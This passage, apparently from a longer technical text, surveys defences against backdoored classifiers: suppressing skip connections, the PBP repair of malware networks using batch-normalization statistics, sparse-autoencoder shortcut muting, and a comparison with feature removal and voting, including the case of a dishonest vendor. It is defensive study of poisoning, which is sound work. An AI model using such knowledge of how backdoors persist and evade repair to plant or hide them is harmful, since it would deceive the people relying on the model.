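A buyer who receives only a trained network can't use any method that changes its training. A forerunner of the decoy defence, by Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts*, looked for the backdoor in connections that a finished network already has. Many image networks contain skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output:

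$$z_i = f(z_{i-1}) + \gamma z_{i-1}.$$

Normally $\gamma$ is 1. Yang and colleagues reduced it in one layer at a time and found that, for some layers, this lowered the attack success rate much faster than clean accuracy. To find such a layer without knowing the real trigger, the defender plants a substitute backdoor and observes which skip connection that backdoor depends on most.

Removing that connection stopped all four attacks on CIFAR-10 but reduced clean accuracy to 13–22%. Yang and colleagues then retrained the layer on a set of clean pictures 10% the size of the training set. Accuracy recovered to about 89–90%, between two and three points below the original, and the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. Weakening the skip connections during training had almost no effect on the attacks, so a network can evidently store a backdoor elsewhere. Networks without skip connections are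 also vulnerable.

For malware classifiers, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *PBP*, developed a repair that needs the network's weights and a small set of clean files. It relies on batch normalization, a common technique in which each layer records the average and variance of its signals during training. Poisoned files contributed to those records, so the records may contain traces of the backdoor. The repair has two stages:

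1. The defender trains a new network on the clean files, rewarding it both for correct answers and for matching the suspect network's records. The weights with the largest gradients are the ones most likely to support the backdoor.
2. The defender adds random noise to the suspect network's weights and retrains it on the clean files. In alternate rounds, the defender also reverses the updates to the weights marked in the previous stage, so that the network unlearns what they do.

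The table gives results for poisoning rates from 0.5% to 5%, with a clean set a tenth the size of the training data.

| | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows files (EMBER) | 99% | 15–18% | 99.0% | 96.4–96.6% |
| Android apps (AndroZoo) | 83–100% | 1–13% | 98.6% | 96.6–96.9% |

Five other methods of retraining the Windows network left the attack success rate at 99% or more. On Android, where the attacker was protecting a single malware family, some of those methods worked at high poisoning rates but not reliably at low ones. The new repair still worked there with fewer than 1,000 clean files.

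On the Windows data, the trigger consisted of influential features and got up to 90% of malware past even a network with no backdoor. Most of the 99% attack success rate was therefore evasion, and a repair that removed only the backdoor would have left the rate near 90%. The repaired network does better because it is more likely to classify files as malicious. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to harmless files that the network now flags. Half of the Windows test files are harmless, so a loss of about 2.4 points means nearly five more false alarms per 100 harmless files, which is a lot for an antivirus program. On the Android data, 20 further rounds of ordinary training recovered part of the lost accuracy, and the attack success rate stayed below 9%.

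The repair requires clean files, and Nguyen and colleagues leave the effect of poisoned ones to future work. It also applies only to neural networks, so it can't repair LightGBM, the model that Severi and colleagues mainly attack. With a decision tree, a defender can prune the leaves instead.

In 2026, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues published a lighter kind of repair in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*. They designed it for accidental shortcuts and did not test it on planted triggers. In one of their datasets, of skin tumour photographs, coloured bandages appear in half of the benign cases but only 0.5% of the malignant ones, so a network can learn that a bandage means "benign".

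Setting the network's own neurons to zero would do too much damage, because each one responds to a mixture of useful and misleading features. The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the signals in a late layer using a larger set of neurons, few of which are active at once. They measured how strongly each new neuron's activity correlated with the presence of a bandage and set the top 1% to zero. They then converted the result back into the layer's original form and passed it to the unchanged classifier.

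With 25 labelled pictures from each of four groups, ResNet50's accuracy on malignant tumours with bandages rose from 33.5% to 74.9%. AlexNet, an older network, improved less, from 38.6% to 52.8%. On bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, AlexNet's accuracy on the hardest group roughly doubled to 41.2%, but two other methods did better.

To use this method against a backdoor, a defender would need examples with the trigger, and so would have to know what the trigger was. If it were a column in a table, overwriting that column before the data reaches the model would be simpler. The method is more likely to be useful for pictures, where a trigger may be hard to erase.

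### How these defences compare with removing features

| Defence | What the defender must know or assume about the trigger | Can it protect a model from a vendor? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing features | which columns could contain it | only by overwriting the columns |
| Voting on separate features | how many features it can use | only if the vendor builds the model this way |
| Decoy branch | that it is easier to learn than the real task | no |
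| Correlation filtering | that a simple feature reveals it | no |
| Suppressing skip connections | nothing specific | yes, with clean examples |
| PBP | nothing specific | yes, with clean examples |
| Muting neurons | which examples contain it | possibly, but untested on triggers |

Removing a column is the only one of these defences that always stops a trigger in that column, but it doesn't protect the remaining columns. Voting protects every column if the trigger is small enough. The other methods come with no such guarantee, and their results come from particular attacks on particular networks.

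A buyer can ask a vendor to use a decoy or filter the training data, but can't easily confirm that a dishonest vendor has done so. With voting, the buyer can see which columns each model receives. If 11 models that share no columns vote 8 to 3 to block a trusted malicious file, a trigger in two columns can change at most two votes, so the file is still blocked even if the vendor has planted a backdoor in all 11.

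The office could also combine voting with removal by deleting the mail-program code, which it doesn't need, and dividing the wording, sender and time of sending among several models. But only the models that read the wording would be much good at separating spam from legitimate mail in new conditions, so the office would have to divide the words among most of the models.
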